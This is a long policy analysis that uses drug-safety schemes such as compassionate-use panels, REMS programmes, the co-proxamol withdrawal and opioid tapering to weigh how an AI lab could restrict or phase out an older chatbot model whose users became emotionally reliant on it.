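Hearings are also slow. The approval stood for the sixteen months between the advisers' vote against Avastin and Hamburg's decision. Since then, the FDA has preferred to give companies several chances to withdraw a use themselves. A lab can avoid most of the delay by suspending the model before the hearing, as long as the hearing can still change the result.

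### Promises made before the result

Regulators approved Genentech's Avastin and Amylyx's Relyvrio before larger trials had finished. When those trials disappointed, Genentech fought for 16 months to keep selling Avastin for breast cancer, while Amylyx withdrew Relyvrio within weeks. The results explain part of the difference, because Avastin still slowed tumours a little while Relyvrio had no measurable effect. But Amylyx had also said publicly, before anyone knew the result, what it would do if the trial failed, so its managers would have found it embarrassing to argue afterwards about what failure meant.

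The promise also made the approval easier to get, which is dangerous because a company can make such a promise to win over doubtful advisers and then find reasons not to keep it. Nobody could have forced Amylyx to keep its word without a long legal process.

OpenAI could have made a promise of this kind in August 2025, but it set no end date or test for GPT-4o. It could have told users that it would restore the model for six months while clinicians compared it with GPT-5, and that it would end access if GPT-4o gave dangerous answers, for instance, 30% more often than GPT-5. An outside body could have held the results.

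### An independent panel

In 2014 the family of Josh Hardy, a seriously ill seven-year-old, asked a small company for an experimental antiviral drug. The company refused, a huge social media campaign followed, and within days the company found a way to supply him. Other children with the same illness, whose parents did not campaign, might have got nothing. The case was in the news when Johnson & Johnson was expecting many requests for daratumumab, a promising cancer drug still in trials and in short supply.

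The company turned to the medical ethics division at New York University, which set up the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee, or CompAC. "Compassionate use" means giving an unapproved drug to a seriously ill patient outside a trial. According to *A Pilot Experiment in Responding to Individual Patient Requests for Compassionate Use* (Caplan, Bateman-House and Waldstreicher, 2019), the committee had eight voting members after two early departures. They were doctors, ethicists and patient representatives from several countries. The chair and deputy chair came from the university and had no vote.

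A patient's doctor sent the request to Janssen, the company's drug division. Janssen's doctors removed cases where the drug looked too risky or where the patient could join a trial or try an approved treatment. The rest went to CompAC without the patient's name, sex or nationality. Three members voted each week, always one doctor, one ethicist and one patient representative. Outside specialists could answer questions but had to leave before the vote. The university kept the members' names secret during the pilot so that nobody could lobby them.

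The panel could only recommend, because the law leaves the final decision with the company. But Janssen had agreed to explain any departure from the panel's advice. Rejected patients could reapply only with new facts, such as a new laboratory result.

Johnson & Johnson's *The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* reports that Janssen received 324 valid requests during the 19-month pilot and screened out 144. The committee considered the other 180 and recommended approving 163. Janssen approved those, plus two more after doctors sent further information. The committee promised an answer within five working days and handled each of six emergencies in one working day.

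These figures show that a panel can be quick and orderly, but they are weaker evidence that it can resist its sponsor. CompAC said yes to 91% of the cases it saw, Janssen was willing to supply the drug free, and the two rarely disagreed. The company also decided which cases the panel saw. NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* states that Johnson & Johnson pays for the panel's staff, though the chair and deputy worked unpaid and members are free to publish.

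MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan write in *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years* that when the panel began, some critics suspected the company wanted someone else to take the blame. All three have worked on the project and consider it a success, as did an outside firm that assessed it. Johnson & Johnson now decides most requests itself, using criteria that CompAC has reviewed, and refers only the unusual ones.

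| Feature of CompAC | Could a lab copy it? |
|---|---|
| An outside institution picks and manages the members | Yes, and it should also control the money once the lab has paid it |
| Members don't know who is asking | Yes, so a user with a million followers gets no advantage |
| Different members vote each week, with their names kept secret | Yes, though the lab should publish the names afterwards |
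| The company must explain why it rejects advice | Yes, and in public |
| Only new facts reopen a case | Yes, for individuals and for campaigns |
| A doctor makes the request | Only for users who have a clinician |
| The company screens cases first | Better not, unless the panel can inspect a random sample of the rejected ones |

CompAC considered fewer than ten cases a month, which would be too slow for a lab. If 5% of the 100,000 people who may still have used GPT-4o each day in early 2026 had applied, a panel working at that pace would have needed more than 40 years. A lab's panel would have to set rules for whole groups of users, such as people who rely on the model because of a disability, and hear only the cases that the rules don't fit, as CompAC does now.

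The panel's purpose would also be different. CompAC shared out a scarce but promising drug among patients who had run out of other treatments. A withdrawn model isn't scarce, and other chatbots are available, so the panel would spend less time than CompAC did on who deserves the model most and more on whether anyone should have it.

CompAC also never learned whether its judgments were good, a weakness that a lab could easily avoid. The panel repeatedly asked what became of the patients it had recommended, but their doctors had to report only side effects. Of the 165 patients Janssen approved, 145 started treatment through the programme, and afterwards the panel could see only how many of them ordered more of the drug. A lab could make follow-up a condition of access, with a short questionnaire every month and a clinician's interview after six months, and give the panel the answers before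 it decides the next case.

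## Which restricted-access schemes for dangerous drugs reduced harm?

The United States had 73 active Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) programmes for drugs in January 2025, according to *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025). All but four went beyond leaflets and letters, for example by requiring training for doctors or tests for patients. Good evidence that these programmes work is rare. The best comes from the programme for the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes severe birth defects. That programme has stopped hundreds of pregnant women from starting the drug. The programme for fast-acting fentanyl did worst, since about half of the patients who received the drug should never have been given it.

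### The parts of a strict scheme

iPLEDGE, the programme for isotretinoin, is the largest REMS, with more than 300,000 new patients a year. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) describes how it works.

| Part | How iPLEDGE does it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Certified prescribers | Doctors read a guide, sign a form and renew every year | To keep out doctors who don't know the danger |
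| Registered patients | The doctor enrols every patient, explains the risks and records whether they can become pregnant | To make sure nobody starts without a warning |
| A test before each supply | Patients who can become pregnant need a negative test for each supply of up to 30 days | To keep the drug from pregnant women |
| Authorisation | Pharmacists may dispense only with a number that the computer issues once every condition is met | To stop people skipping steps |
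| A closed supply chain | Wholesalers sell only to certified pharmacies and accept audits | To keep the drug inside the scheme |
| A registry of outcomes | Staff interview women who became pregnant, if they agree | To find out what went wrong |

A 24-year-old woman starting isotretinoin in 2023 needed two negative pregnancy tests at least 19 days apart, and had to use two forms of contraception or commit to abstinence. She and her doctor each entered her contraception into the system, and the pharmacist could not get authorisation if the two entries gave different main methods. She also had to answer questions about the risks and collect her pills within seven days of the second test.

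### Isotretinoin

Isotretinoin's makers first tried weaker measures, relying on warnings to doctors and patients from 1982 and adding education and consent forms in 1988. In 2000 the FDA's advisers heard that 36% of women of childbearing age had started treatment without a pregnancy test. Under the next programme, in 2001, doctors put a yellow sticker, much like alosetron's, on prescriptions to show that they had counselled and tested the patient. Well over 90% of prescriptions carried the sticker, but about 9% of the women who received a stickered prescription said they had not had a pregnancy test.

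iPLEDGE replaced the sticker in 2006. Doctors now had to enter the result of each month's test, and without it the pharmacist could not get an authorisation. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (2006) notes that thalidomide and clozapine already had programmes of this kind, but for far fewer patients. Pharmacists mostly obeyed. In recent years, they dispensed without authorisation at most twice for every 10,000 authorised prescriptions.

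IPMG, the manufacturers' group, reports in its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023) that iPLEDGE had detected at least 516 pregnancies just before treatment by the end of 2021. All these women had tested negative when they enrolled and positive on the second test. Some doctors would have repeated the test without iPLEDGE, so we can't attribute every detection to the programme.

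Many more pregnancies occurred despite the programme. The registry received between 182 and 189 reports in each of five recent reporting periods, or just under one for every 1,000 women treated. Most of these women conceived while taking the drug, which a pregnancy test can't prevent. The monthly test helped limit how long the fetus was exposed, typically to 16 or 17 days, but isotretinoin can cause severe defects even after brief use. A few women in each period had taken leftover pills. When the FDA's advisers reviewed the programme in 2011, their chair concluded that "there will be failures no matter what you do", short of banning the drug.

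The FDA considers iPLEDGE's goal of preventing exposure met, partly because the number of pregnancies has been stable, but that doesn't establish whether another programme would have done better. The manufacturers compare their rate with the 45 unintended pregnancies a year per 1,000 American women aged 15 to 44, though they admit that the two are not directly comparable. A course of isotretinoin usually lasts 15 to 20 weeks, so a fairer comparison would be 13 to 17 pregnancies per 1,000 women over that period. That is still far above the manufacturers' rate of one, but iPLEDGE counts only reported pregnancies.

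Canada's programme is voluntary. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarises a study of 59,271 Canadian women that found 3.1 to 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users during treatment, depending on how the researchers defined pregnancy. That looks several times worse than iPLEDGE's rate, but if only one in four pregnancies is reported to iPLEDGE, the two rates could be about the same. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* (2025) cites data suggesting that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce exposure compared with the sticker programme. So iPLEDGE prevented some harm, but nobody has shown that its extra rules prevented much more than the simpler programme.

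Some of those rules burdened patients. A woman who missed the seven-day window for her first prescription had to wait at least 19 days from her last test before trying again. Between 15% and 20% of women missed the window. The wait revealed 12 pregnancies in nearly five years. The FDA's figures imply that at least 200,000 women a year took the drug, so the rule probably delayed tens of thousands of treatments.

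The FDA has since dropped the wait. According to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, rules approved in February 2026, which took effect 180 days later, let a woman repeat the pregnancy test immediately in a medical setting. Doctors may also accept home tests after treatment has started. FDA staff had opposed home tests in 2023 because some patients had falsified them, although the number of reported pregnancies stayed stable when the agency allowed home tests during the pandemic.

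A system that can block supply can also do so by accident. In December 2021 the manufacturers moved iPLEDGE to a new computer platform, and many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not log in. Treatment stopped for patients who had broken no rules, and the manufacturers were still restoring accounts a month later.

### Thalidomide

By the time Germany and other countries withdrew thalidomide in 1961 and 1962, some 10,000 children had been born with injuries from it, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Doctors later found that it helped with a painful complication of leprosy, and it is now also used to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. *Thalidomide—Then and Now* describes the American safeguards, which include a confidential monthly survey and a negative pregnancy test before a woman of reproductive age gets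 a prescription.

*Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs* (Brown, Kesselheim and Sarpatwari, 2023) compared 11 programmes that aim to prevent birth defects. The rules for thalidomide and its close chemical relatives were the strictest, with weekly pregnancy tests in the first month. But these drugs mainly treat multiple myeloma, and few women who could become pregnant have that disease, so there would be few pregnancies under almost any rules. A low count would be weak evidence that the weekly tests help.

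Brown and colleagues also found that the strictness of a programme's rules did not always match the drug's risk. Mycophenolate, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, is known to cause malformations in humans, yet its programme only made recommendations. For most of the drugs, there was no human evidence of birth defects. Pharma Now's *FDA Removes ERA Embryofetal Toxicity REMS Requirements* (2026) reports that the FDA began dropping such rules for one class of drugs in April 2025, after two decades of data on human pregnancies. A lab that restricts a model on thin evidence should also set an early date for reviewing the restriction.

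### Clozapine

According to The Medical Letter (2025), clozapine is generally considered the most effective drug for schizophrenia and reduces the risk of suicide more than other antipsychotics do. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. An FDA review cited in Worst Pills, Best Pills found that about 1% of users develop it and up to 6% of those die, or at most 6 in every 10,000 users.

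A blood test can show a shortage of white blood cells caused by clozapine before the patient gets an infection, which gives the doctor time to stop the drug. The United States therefore had a safety programme for clozapine from 1989. In the programme's final form, pharmacists had to check that a patient was enrolled and had a recent blood count before dispensing it.

It is hard to say how many deaths the blood tests prevented. Most of the patients counted in the death rate were probably being tested, so the rate doesn't show how many would have died without monitoring. To estimate that, researchers would need a similar group of patients who had no tests, and no ethics board is likely to approve such a study.

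The programme also kept some people from treatment. Patients and carers told the FDA that it could impede access, and anyone who missed a blood test or whose doctor forgot to report one could be left without an antipsychotic. Counting only the infections it prevented would therefore be a mistake. As a hypothetical example, suppose that among 10,000 people who need clozapine, compulsory reporting saves two from a fatal infection because their doctors would otherwise have forgotten the test. If the paperwork keeps 500 others off the drug and 1% of them die by suicide as a result, the rule causes five deaths and prevents two.

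The FDA reviewed 20 years of data on clozapine to see whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it, and how well they monitored patients. Its advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping the requirements. One of them, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, hoped for ways to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach" (Psychiatric News, *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine*, 2024). The FDA ended the programme on 13 June 2025 (FDA, 2025). Pharmacists no longer need to see blood test results, but the FDA still tells doctors to test patients, especially in the first months, when the risk is highest.

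The FDA removed the compulsory check because it thought doctors would keep testing without it. It could reach that view only after psychiatrists had spent decades learning about the risk. Few clinicians know how to recognise a harmful attachment to a chatbot, so a lab couldn't rely on their habits in the same way.

### Fast-acting fentanyl

Fentanyl is a very strong opioid. Some versions dissolve in the mouth and act within minutes. The FDA approved these only for sudden bursts of cancer pain in people who already take opioids around the clock, whose bodies have adapted to them. In anyone else, any dose could slow breathing enough to kill.

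A REMS for these products began in March 2012. Doctors, pharmacists and patients had to enrol and certify that they understood the rules. A year later, about nine in ten of those surveyed in each group knew the drug was unsafe for people without opioid tolerance.

Many patients who were not opioid-tolerant got fast-acting fentanyl despite the FDA's restrictions. *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) is based on 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained under freedom of information law. In the programme's fourth year, an analysis of insurance claims showed that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) were not opioid-tolerant. A year later the figure was between 35% and 55%, depending on the product. A third of surveyed doctors also said they prescribed the drugs for long-term pain unrelated to cancer.

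The insurance figures may be somewhat too high, since patients who paid cash for their other opioids would appear to have taken none. The FDA asked the manufacturers to check the method. But even if the method was wrong about half of the patients it counted, thousands of people outside the permitted group got the drug. Rollman and colleagues could not say how many people died or overdosed, because the FDA had blacked out much of the safety data.

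The drug makers were responsible for finding doctors who broke the rules and could suspend or expel them, but each expulsion would have cost the makers sales. Over five years they reported no case of a doctor prescribing to the wrong patients and expelled nobody for it. They relied on complaints, call-centre reports and the programme's own database, although the insurance claims that revealed the problem were available throughout.

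The FDA was slow to act. It took more than three years to ask for the insurance analysis, and it usually took eight to ten months to respond to the companies' annual reports. It also weakened one rule. Doctors originally had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After the companies and some doctors complained that the rules restricted doctors' judgment, the FDA let doctors sign instead that they understood what opioid tolerance meant, which they could truthfully do even if they prescribed the drug to patients who weren't opioid tolerant.

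Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate* describes a separate analysis of prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Prescriptions fell during the programme's first year but had nearly returned to their old level by the end of 2014. A lab that restricts a model should therefore not declare success after a few good months.

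In December 2017, the FDA concluded that the programme was failing to meet most of its objectives. The agency tightened the rules in March 2019, a month after Rollman's team published its study. Doctors now had to document each patient's opioid tolerance (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*).

### Can anyone show that a REMS works?

In 2013, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 99 programmes that the FDA had approved by the end of 2011 (Drug Topics, *OIG examines overall effectiveness of FDA's REMS program*, 2013) and found little evidence that they reduced harm. The FDA could ask companies for specific information about whether a programme worked but could not require it (HHS OIG, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data*, 2013).

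According to the National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Testimony at FDA Meeting on Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*, a review of company assessments of 49 programmes found that nearly half of the assessments lacked information the FDA had requested, and that only seven programmes met all their goals. The other 42 may still have done some good, but so much information was missing that it was often impossible to tell.

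A former hospital pharmacist gave the same testimony, saying that some REMS orders took an hour or more to process. The pharmacist might have over 300 orders to check in a typical eight-hour shift, or about a minute and a half for each. Staff under that pressure will skip steps unless something stops them.

The FDA has since proposed a better way to plan these programmes. Under its 2024 draft guidance, a company would first write down what is going wrong in ordinary care, which action should fix it, and how to measure whether it had. Toyserkani and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, say the agency used this method to review clozapine. The method would have exposed the flaw in the fentanyl programme, whose plan set a target for survey answers (65% correct) but no limit on how many of the wrong patients could receive the drug.

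### What separated the stronger schemes from the weaker?

| | Isotretinoin | Clozapine, until 2025 | Fast-acting fentanyl, until 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Pregnancy test | Blood count | None, only doctors' statements |
| Could the check stop supply? | Yes, for each month's pills | Yes | Only for people who had not enrolled |
| Room for discretion | Little, since the computer applies the rules | Little, since pharmacists needed a blood count | A lot, and companies that profited from sales used it |
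| Outcome data | Many pregnancies lack details | Several large studies over 20 years | Surveys first, insurance claims years later |
| Burden | Heavy, lighter since 2026 | Too heavy for what it added | Lighter after doctors complained |

Isotretinoin's manufacturers run iPLEDGE, which shows that a company with a stake in sales can run a reasonably effective scheme. They have less room to cheat because the computer system blocks authorisation when a test result is missing, whereas the fentanyl companies had to decide whom to investigate. A financial interest does the most damage when decisions require judgment, and deciding whether a person relies too much on a chatbot would require a lot of judgment.

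Drug makers can also misuse safety rules to protect their profits. AJMC's *Study Criticizes FDA Safety Oversight of Rapid-Release Fentanyl* notes that generic drug makers have accused brand-name companies of using REMS to delay competition, as happened with alosetron. A lab might similarly reserve a popular old model for its most expensive subscription and call that a safety measure.

### What could play the part of the blood test?

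A blood count is a good warning sign because it changes before the patient falls ill and is hard to fake. Emotional reliance, which OpenAI's router was likely to miss, has no comparable sign, but a lab could try several.

| Possible sign | What it might catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp rise in hours of use | Someone who goes from one hour a day to four | Also flags a novelist near a deadline |
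| A monthly questionnaire about friends, sleep and mood | Someone who has stopped seeing people | Users who want to keep the model can lie |
| Software that rates conversations for reliance | Someone who keeps saying that nobody else understands them | It has to read private conversations |
| A planned week on another model | Someone who can't cope without the old one | The week may itself cause distress |
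| An interview with a clinician | Problems that the other measures miss | Expensive, and users can still hide things |

A change in how much someone uses the model is probably more informative than their total use. A disabled woman who has used it for three hours a day for a year and still sees her sister every Sunday may be fine, but a man whose use has tripled since he lost his job might not be.

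A lab could use easily measured signs, such as rising use, to decide whom to interview. Suppose 10,000 people have restricted access to the model, and 200 of them are becoming seriously reliant on it. A rule based on rising use might correctly flag 160 of the 200 and wrongly flag 490 others. Cutting off all 650 would mostly punish people who aren't becoming seriously reliant. But interviewing each of them for half an hour would take only 325 hours, or about a month of full-time work for two clinicians.

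But the lab would first have to show that the signs predict harm. It could record every sign for six months in 5,000 volunteers who use its current models, then have clinicians assess each person without seeing the records. If rising use did not predict who became isolated or unwell, the lab should stop treating it as a warning sign. Without a sign that passes such a test, restricted access to GPT-4o would resemble the fentanyl programme, because users would confirm that they understood the risk but nobody would check whether they were in danger.

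### Stopping access without punishing people for paperwork

A lab could require each person to pass a check every 30 days to keep access to a model. It would also have to close other routes to the model, such as outside services that use the API. iPLEDGE closes such routes by binding wholesalers to its rules, and a lab could similarly bind companies that resell its models.

If a user forgets the questionnaire, the lab should send a reminder and allow a week's grace, because losing the model overnight could hurt someone who relies on it. The lab should move users who show real signs of harm to a safer model, let them read their old conversations, and give them a person to talk to. It should also have a plan to avoid cutting everyone off if the checking system itself breaks down, as iPLEDGE's did.

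The burden matters most for people with the best case for access. A user who is too weak to type may struggle with a 40-question form, and a depressed user may not open it. The lab could offer the check by voice and count how many people drop out at each step. It should also compare how many people each rule delays with how many it protects, and remove any rule that does as badly as isotretinoin's 19-day wait.

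### Who could be the gatekeeper?

A user's own doctor or therapist is a better gatekeeper than the lab because they earn nothing from the model. But most users have no therapist, and those who do may pressure theirs to sign a letter supporting access. The therapist also sees the patient for perhaps an hour a week and never sees the chats. Doctors who prescribed alosetron declared themselves qualified and then often failed to report harm, so a therapist's letter should count as useful information but not as the only check.

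An outside institution, such as a university clinic, would be better placed to set the limits and conduct the interviews. The lab would pay it a fixed sum, however many people it approved, and would run the automatic part of the check on its own servers. The institution would inspect the software and could suspend any user's access or end the scheme. Without the power to end the scheme, it could end up like the FDA with fentanyl, asking for more data every year while the wrong people kept getting the product.

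The institution should also say in advance what result would end the scheme, as Amylyx did with Relyvrio. For example, it could end the scheme if more than 2% of participants had serious problems within six months, or if the share was clearly higher than among similar people using the newer model. The right threshold is debatable, but the fentanyl programme shows the danger of not setting one.

To apply such a limit, the institution needs to know what happens to nearly everyone. iPLEDGE's registry is voluntary and lacks follow-up on at least a third of pregnancies. In one recent period, the causes of 95 out of 184 pregnancies were unknown. The fentanyl surveys were worse. Only 4% to 10% of the people contacted replied before the companies stopped at about 300 responses per group. The lab should therefore make follow-up a condition of access. It should also compare people's answers with its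 usage records, because the fentanyl companies' surveys looked reassuring until someone checked them against insurance claims.

### What would monitoring cost in privacy?

iPLEDGE collects more personal information than the clozapine program, which collected a blood test result. It also covers women's pregnancy tests and contraception, and some women avoid its pregnancy registry. The FDA suspects that they don't want to share personal health information without complete anonymity. Its advisers asked the manufacturers to find out why patients stay away, according to Citeline's *iPLEDGE REMS*. Records of pregnancy and contraception have become more sensitive since 2022, when the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion.

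Conversations with a chatbot can reveal far more than either. Someone who has confided in GPT-4o every night for a year may have described an affair, a crime or a friend's illness, and the friend never agreed to be monitored. The lab probably stores many of these conversations already, but searching them for signs of emotional trouble creates a new record, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand in a divorce case.

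Monitoring can also make the evidence it collects less reliable. If a woman knows that software screens her messages for loneliness, she may stop telling the model that she is lonely, and the lab will conclude that she is getting better. She also loses the chance to talk about it, which may be why she wanted the model.

The lab can reduce these drawbacks by starting with the least intrusive measure, hours of use, which it can track without reading any messages. If hours predict harm nearly as well as software that reads every message, the lab should use only the hours. If it needs the text, the software could produce a score, keep it for three months and save no extracts. The lab should not use the score for advertising or training, and clinicians should see a conversation only if the user chooses to show it to them.

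Monitoring is voluntary in the sense that users who refuse it can still use the newer model, but users desperate to keep a companion may agree to anything. They are also the users it is most important to monitor. The lab should therefore limit what it collects, even from users who would let it read everything.

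## Which ways of phasing out a product did least harm?

A phase-out ends everyone's access to a dangerous product in announced steps, unlike restricted access, which keeps it available to some people indefinitely. Britain phased out the painkiller co-proxamol over three years. Deaths from it fell by more than 90%, with little sign that people switched to other poisons. By contrast, several studies found that overdoses and mental health crises became more common when American doctors cut the doses of patients on long-term opioids. When a drug company made the opioid OxyContin harder to misuse, some users appear to have moved to heroin.

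### Co-proxamol's three-year phase-out

Co-proxamol combined a small dose of paracetamol with a weak opioid. An overdose could stop breathing or the heart, and most people who died did so before they reached hospital. In the late 1990s, people in England and Wales used it for suicide more often than any other single drug.

British regulators had warned doctors about the drug since 1985, with little effect. In January 2005 the chairman of their advisory committee, Gordon Duff, announced its withdrawal in the Committee on Safety of Medicines' *Withdrawal of co-proxamol products and interim updated prescribing information* (2005). The committee had found no good evidence that co-proxamol worked better than full-strength paracetamol, and no group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Duff gave doctors these instructions:

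- Start no new patients on the drug.
- Move existing patients to another treatment at their next routine review, and reassure them that they need not stop at once.
- Do not prescribe it to anyone who is suicidal, prone to addiction or dependent on alcohol.
- Ask patients to return unused pills to a pharmacy.

He also sent a list of alternatives to try in order, starting with ordinary paracetamol. The committee expected this to take six to twelve months, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) let the licences run until the end of 2007.

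Co-proxamol prescriptions fell quickly. *Co-Proxamol Withdrawal has Reduced Suicide From Drugs in Scotland* (Sandilands and Bateman) reports a 60% drop in Scotland within six months. *Effect of withdrawal of co-proxamol on prescribing and deaths from drug poisoning* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2009) reports that England and Wales had 59% fewer prescriptions over the three years than expected from the earlier trend. Prescriptions dropped again at the start of 2008, when the licences ended.

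*Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) counts deaths after the drug was withdrawn. The figures cover suicides, probable suicides and accidents in which the person took only one drug, with or without alcohol.

| Year | Deaths from co-proxamol | Deaths from seven other common painkillers |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 230 | 233 |
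| 2005 | 157 | 254 |
| 2006 | 81 | 287 |
| 2007 | 61 | 209 |
| 2008 | 34 | 257 |
| 2009 | 26 | 267 |
| 2010 | 10 | 257 |

Hawton's team estimated that withdrawing co-proxamol prevented about 600 deaths in six years, or 100 a year. The MHRA (2009) claimed about 300 a year, which is close to the total number of deaths from the drug each year before 2005. Hawton's estimate is more credible because it accounts for the fall in deaths that was already under way. It may be somewhat too low, since it leaves out people who took co-proxamol with other drugs.

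### Did people turn to other poisons?

Hawton and colleagues tested whether extra deaths from other painkillers cancelled out the benefit of withdrawing co-proxamol. They fitted a trend to quarterly deaths from 1998 to 2004, extended it to 2010 and compared it with the actual deaths. Doctors prescribed more of the substitutes, but deaths from the seven other painkillers were only about 8 a quarter above the trend, while co-proxamol deaths were 25 a quarter below it.

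The increase of 8 could easily be chance, so the researchers concluded that no significant substitution had occurred. But their margin of error runs from 7 fewer deaths to 24 more, so on these statistics alone, substitution could have cancelled most of the benefit. The yearly counts are more reassuring, because deaths from co-proxamol fell by 220 between 2004 and 2010, while deaths from the other painkillers rose by 24.

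The study did not check whether people switched from poisoning to other methods. The total number of suicides hardly changed, which the researchers think may reflect the recession that began in 2008.

### Would a sudden stop have saved more people?

Ireland removed the same drug in one step in January 2006. Sales to pharmacies fell from 40 million tablets in 2005 to 500,000 in 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* (Corcoran, Reulbach and colleagues, 2010) tracked overdoses treated in Irish emergency departments. The table compares these overdoses with deaths in England and Wales, each relative to its average for the three years before the withdrawal began.

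| | Fall in Irish overdoses | Fall in deaths in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 72% | 32% |
| Second year | 84% | 65% |
| Third year | 94% | 74% |

If co-proxamol deaths in England and Wales had fallen as fast as Irish overdoses did, about 115 people would have died in those three years instead of 299. This comparison is rough, because non-fatal overdoses may not fall at the same rate as deaths. The British figures also count deaths by date of registration, so the 2005 figure includes some from before the announcement.

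Irish doctors switched many patients from co-proxamol to similar prescription painkillers, whose sales rose by 48%. Overdoses with those painkillers rose too, but by only a fifth as much as co-proxamol overdoses fell. Sales of co-proxamol fell faster than overdoses with it, probably because people still had pills at home.

The slower British withdrawal therefore probably led to more deaths. It also gave patients more time to find another treatment, but neither Hawton's nor Corcoran's team measured pain or distress, so we don't know how much the extra time helped them.

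### The exception that never ended

Some patients said that nothing but co-proxamol worked. MHRA's *Co-proxamol withdrawal* (2007) explained that doctors could still take responsibility for prescribing it to these patients after its licences ended. The regulator set no end date for this exception.

The exception has lasted almost two decades. By 2017 the health service in England and Wales was spending over £5.8 million a year on co-proxamol, according to PrescQIPP's *Reviewing existing co-proxamol patients* (2022). With few buyers left, 100 tablets cost about £165, compared with £2 for paracetamol. The high price did little to end the exception because the health service paid it. The Bennett Institute's *Co-proxamol* (2025) reports that spending had fallen to about £2 million a year, but some doctors were still starting new patients on the drug. More than 200 people have died from co-proxamol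 since its withdrawal.

Campaigners have the opposite complaint. The petition *Coproxamol; Demand That Co-proxamol Is Relicensed* protests that patients who couldn't find a willing doctor had to go without. Both complaints can be right, because when each doctor decides alone, a cautious one will refuse a patient who has tried everything else, while a less cautious one starts a new patient on the drug. A lab that lets individual support staff grant exceptions for a withdrawn model should expect the same inconsistency.

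### How an existing-user clause shrinks

In 2005 the FDA limited gefitinib, a lung cancer pill, to patients who were benefiting from it or had benefited before, so almost nobody new could start. A large trial had failed to show that the drug helped people live longer, but some patients' tumours had clearly responded.

Such a group can shrink quickly. *Use of gefitinib (‘Iressa’, ZD1839) in advanced non-small-cell lung cancer*, by Bendel, Häusler and colleagues, followed 50 German patients who took the drug in 2002 and 2003. Half had taken it for 12.5 weeks or less. Patients who responded stayed on it longer, but advanced lung cancer usually progresses, and then there is little reason to keep taking the drug.

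Chatbot users have no such reason to stop. The table shows how much this matters for 10,000 existing users, assuming that a constant share of those remaining leaves each month, so their number halves at regular intervals.

| | Half leave every 3 months | Half leave every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Users left after 1 year | 625 | 7,071 |
| Users left after 5 years | 0 | 1,768 |
| Total use with no end date | 3,600 person-years | 28,900 person-years |
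| Total use if access ends after 1 year | 3,400 person-years | 8,500 person-years |

An end date hardly matters when users leave quickly, because the clause alone achieves nearly all of the reduction in use. If they leave slowly, ending access after a year prevents about 70% of the use that would otherwise follow.

A model like GPT-4o is probably closer to the slow case, and even that may be too optimistic, since the users who remain are increasingly the attached ones. An existing-user clause for a chatbot therefore needs an end date, which Replika's clause lacked. A lab could also make users renew their access every three months, which would remove people who had merely forgotten to switch. It should tie access to a person instead of an account, so that users who lose interest can't sell their logins to people who badly want the model.

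### What happened when doctors cut opioid doses?

Stopping a product is itself dangerous for some people. American doctors had prescribed opioids to millions of people with chronic pain, and came under pressure to cut back as overdose deaths rose. After new federal guidance in 2016, some states and health systems set strict dose limits with few exceptions.

In April 2019 the FDA warned that it had received reports of serious harm to opioid-dependent patients whose doctors had suddenly stopped their opioids or cut the dose quickly. The reported harms included withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain, distress and suicide. The agency changed the drugs' labels to advise doctors to lower the dose gradually, at a pace that suits the patient.

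Tapering also carried risks. In a study published in JAMA in 2021, Alicia Agnoli and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, examined the records of more than 113,000 patients who had taken a fairly high dose of opioids for at least a year. They counted any cut of at least 15% within 60 days as a taper. According to the American Pharmacists Association's *Patients on high doses of opioid analgesics risk overdose when tapering*, patients who tapered had 68% more overdoses. According to the abstract in Physician's Weekly, they also had more than twice as many mental health crises, an extra 4.3 a year for every 100 patients, which implies a rise from about 3 to nearly 8.

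Faster dose cuts were associated with more harm. For each extra 10% cut from the dose per month, mental health crises were 18% more common and overdoses 9% more common. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis*, excerpted in Drug War Facts, reports that patients tapered at any speed above the slowest (under 10% a month) had higher rates of both. Patients who started on higher doses were also at greater risk.

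### Did the tapering cause the harm?

Agnoli's team could not assign patients to taper at random, so something else may explain part of the result. For example, a doctor might learn that a patient has started drinking heavily and cut the patient's opioid dose for safety. If the patient is in hospital after an overdose a month later, the drinking may have caused both the taper and the overdose.

*Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) reduced this problem by comparing 19,377 of the tapered patients with themselves. The researchers expected fewer crises after the difficult first year, but found more.

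| Events per 100 patients a year | Before the taper | 1 to 2 years after it began |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose or withdrawal | 3.5 | 5.4 |
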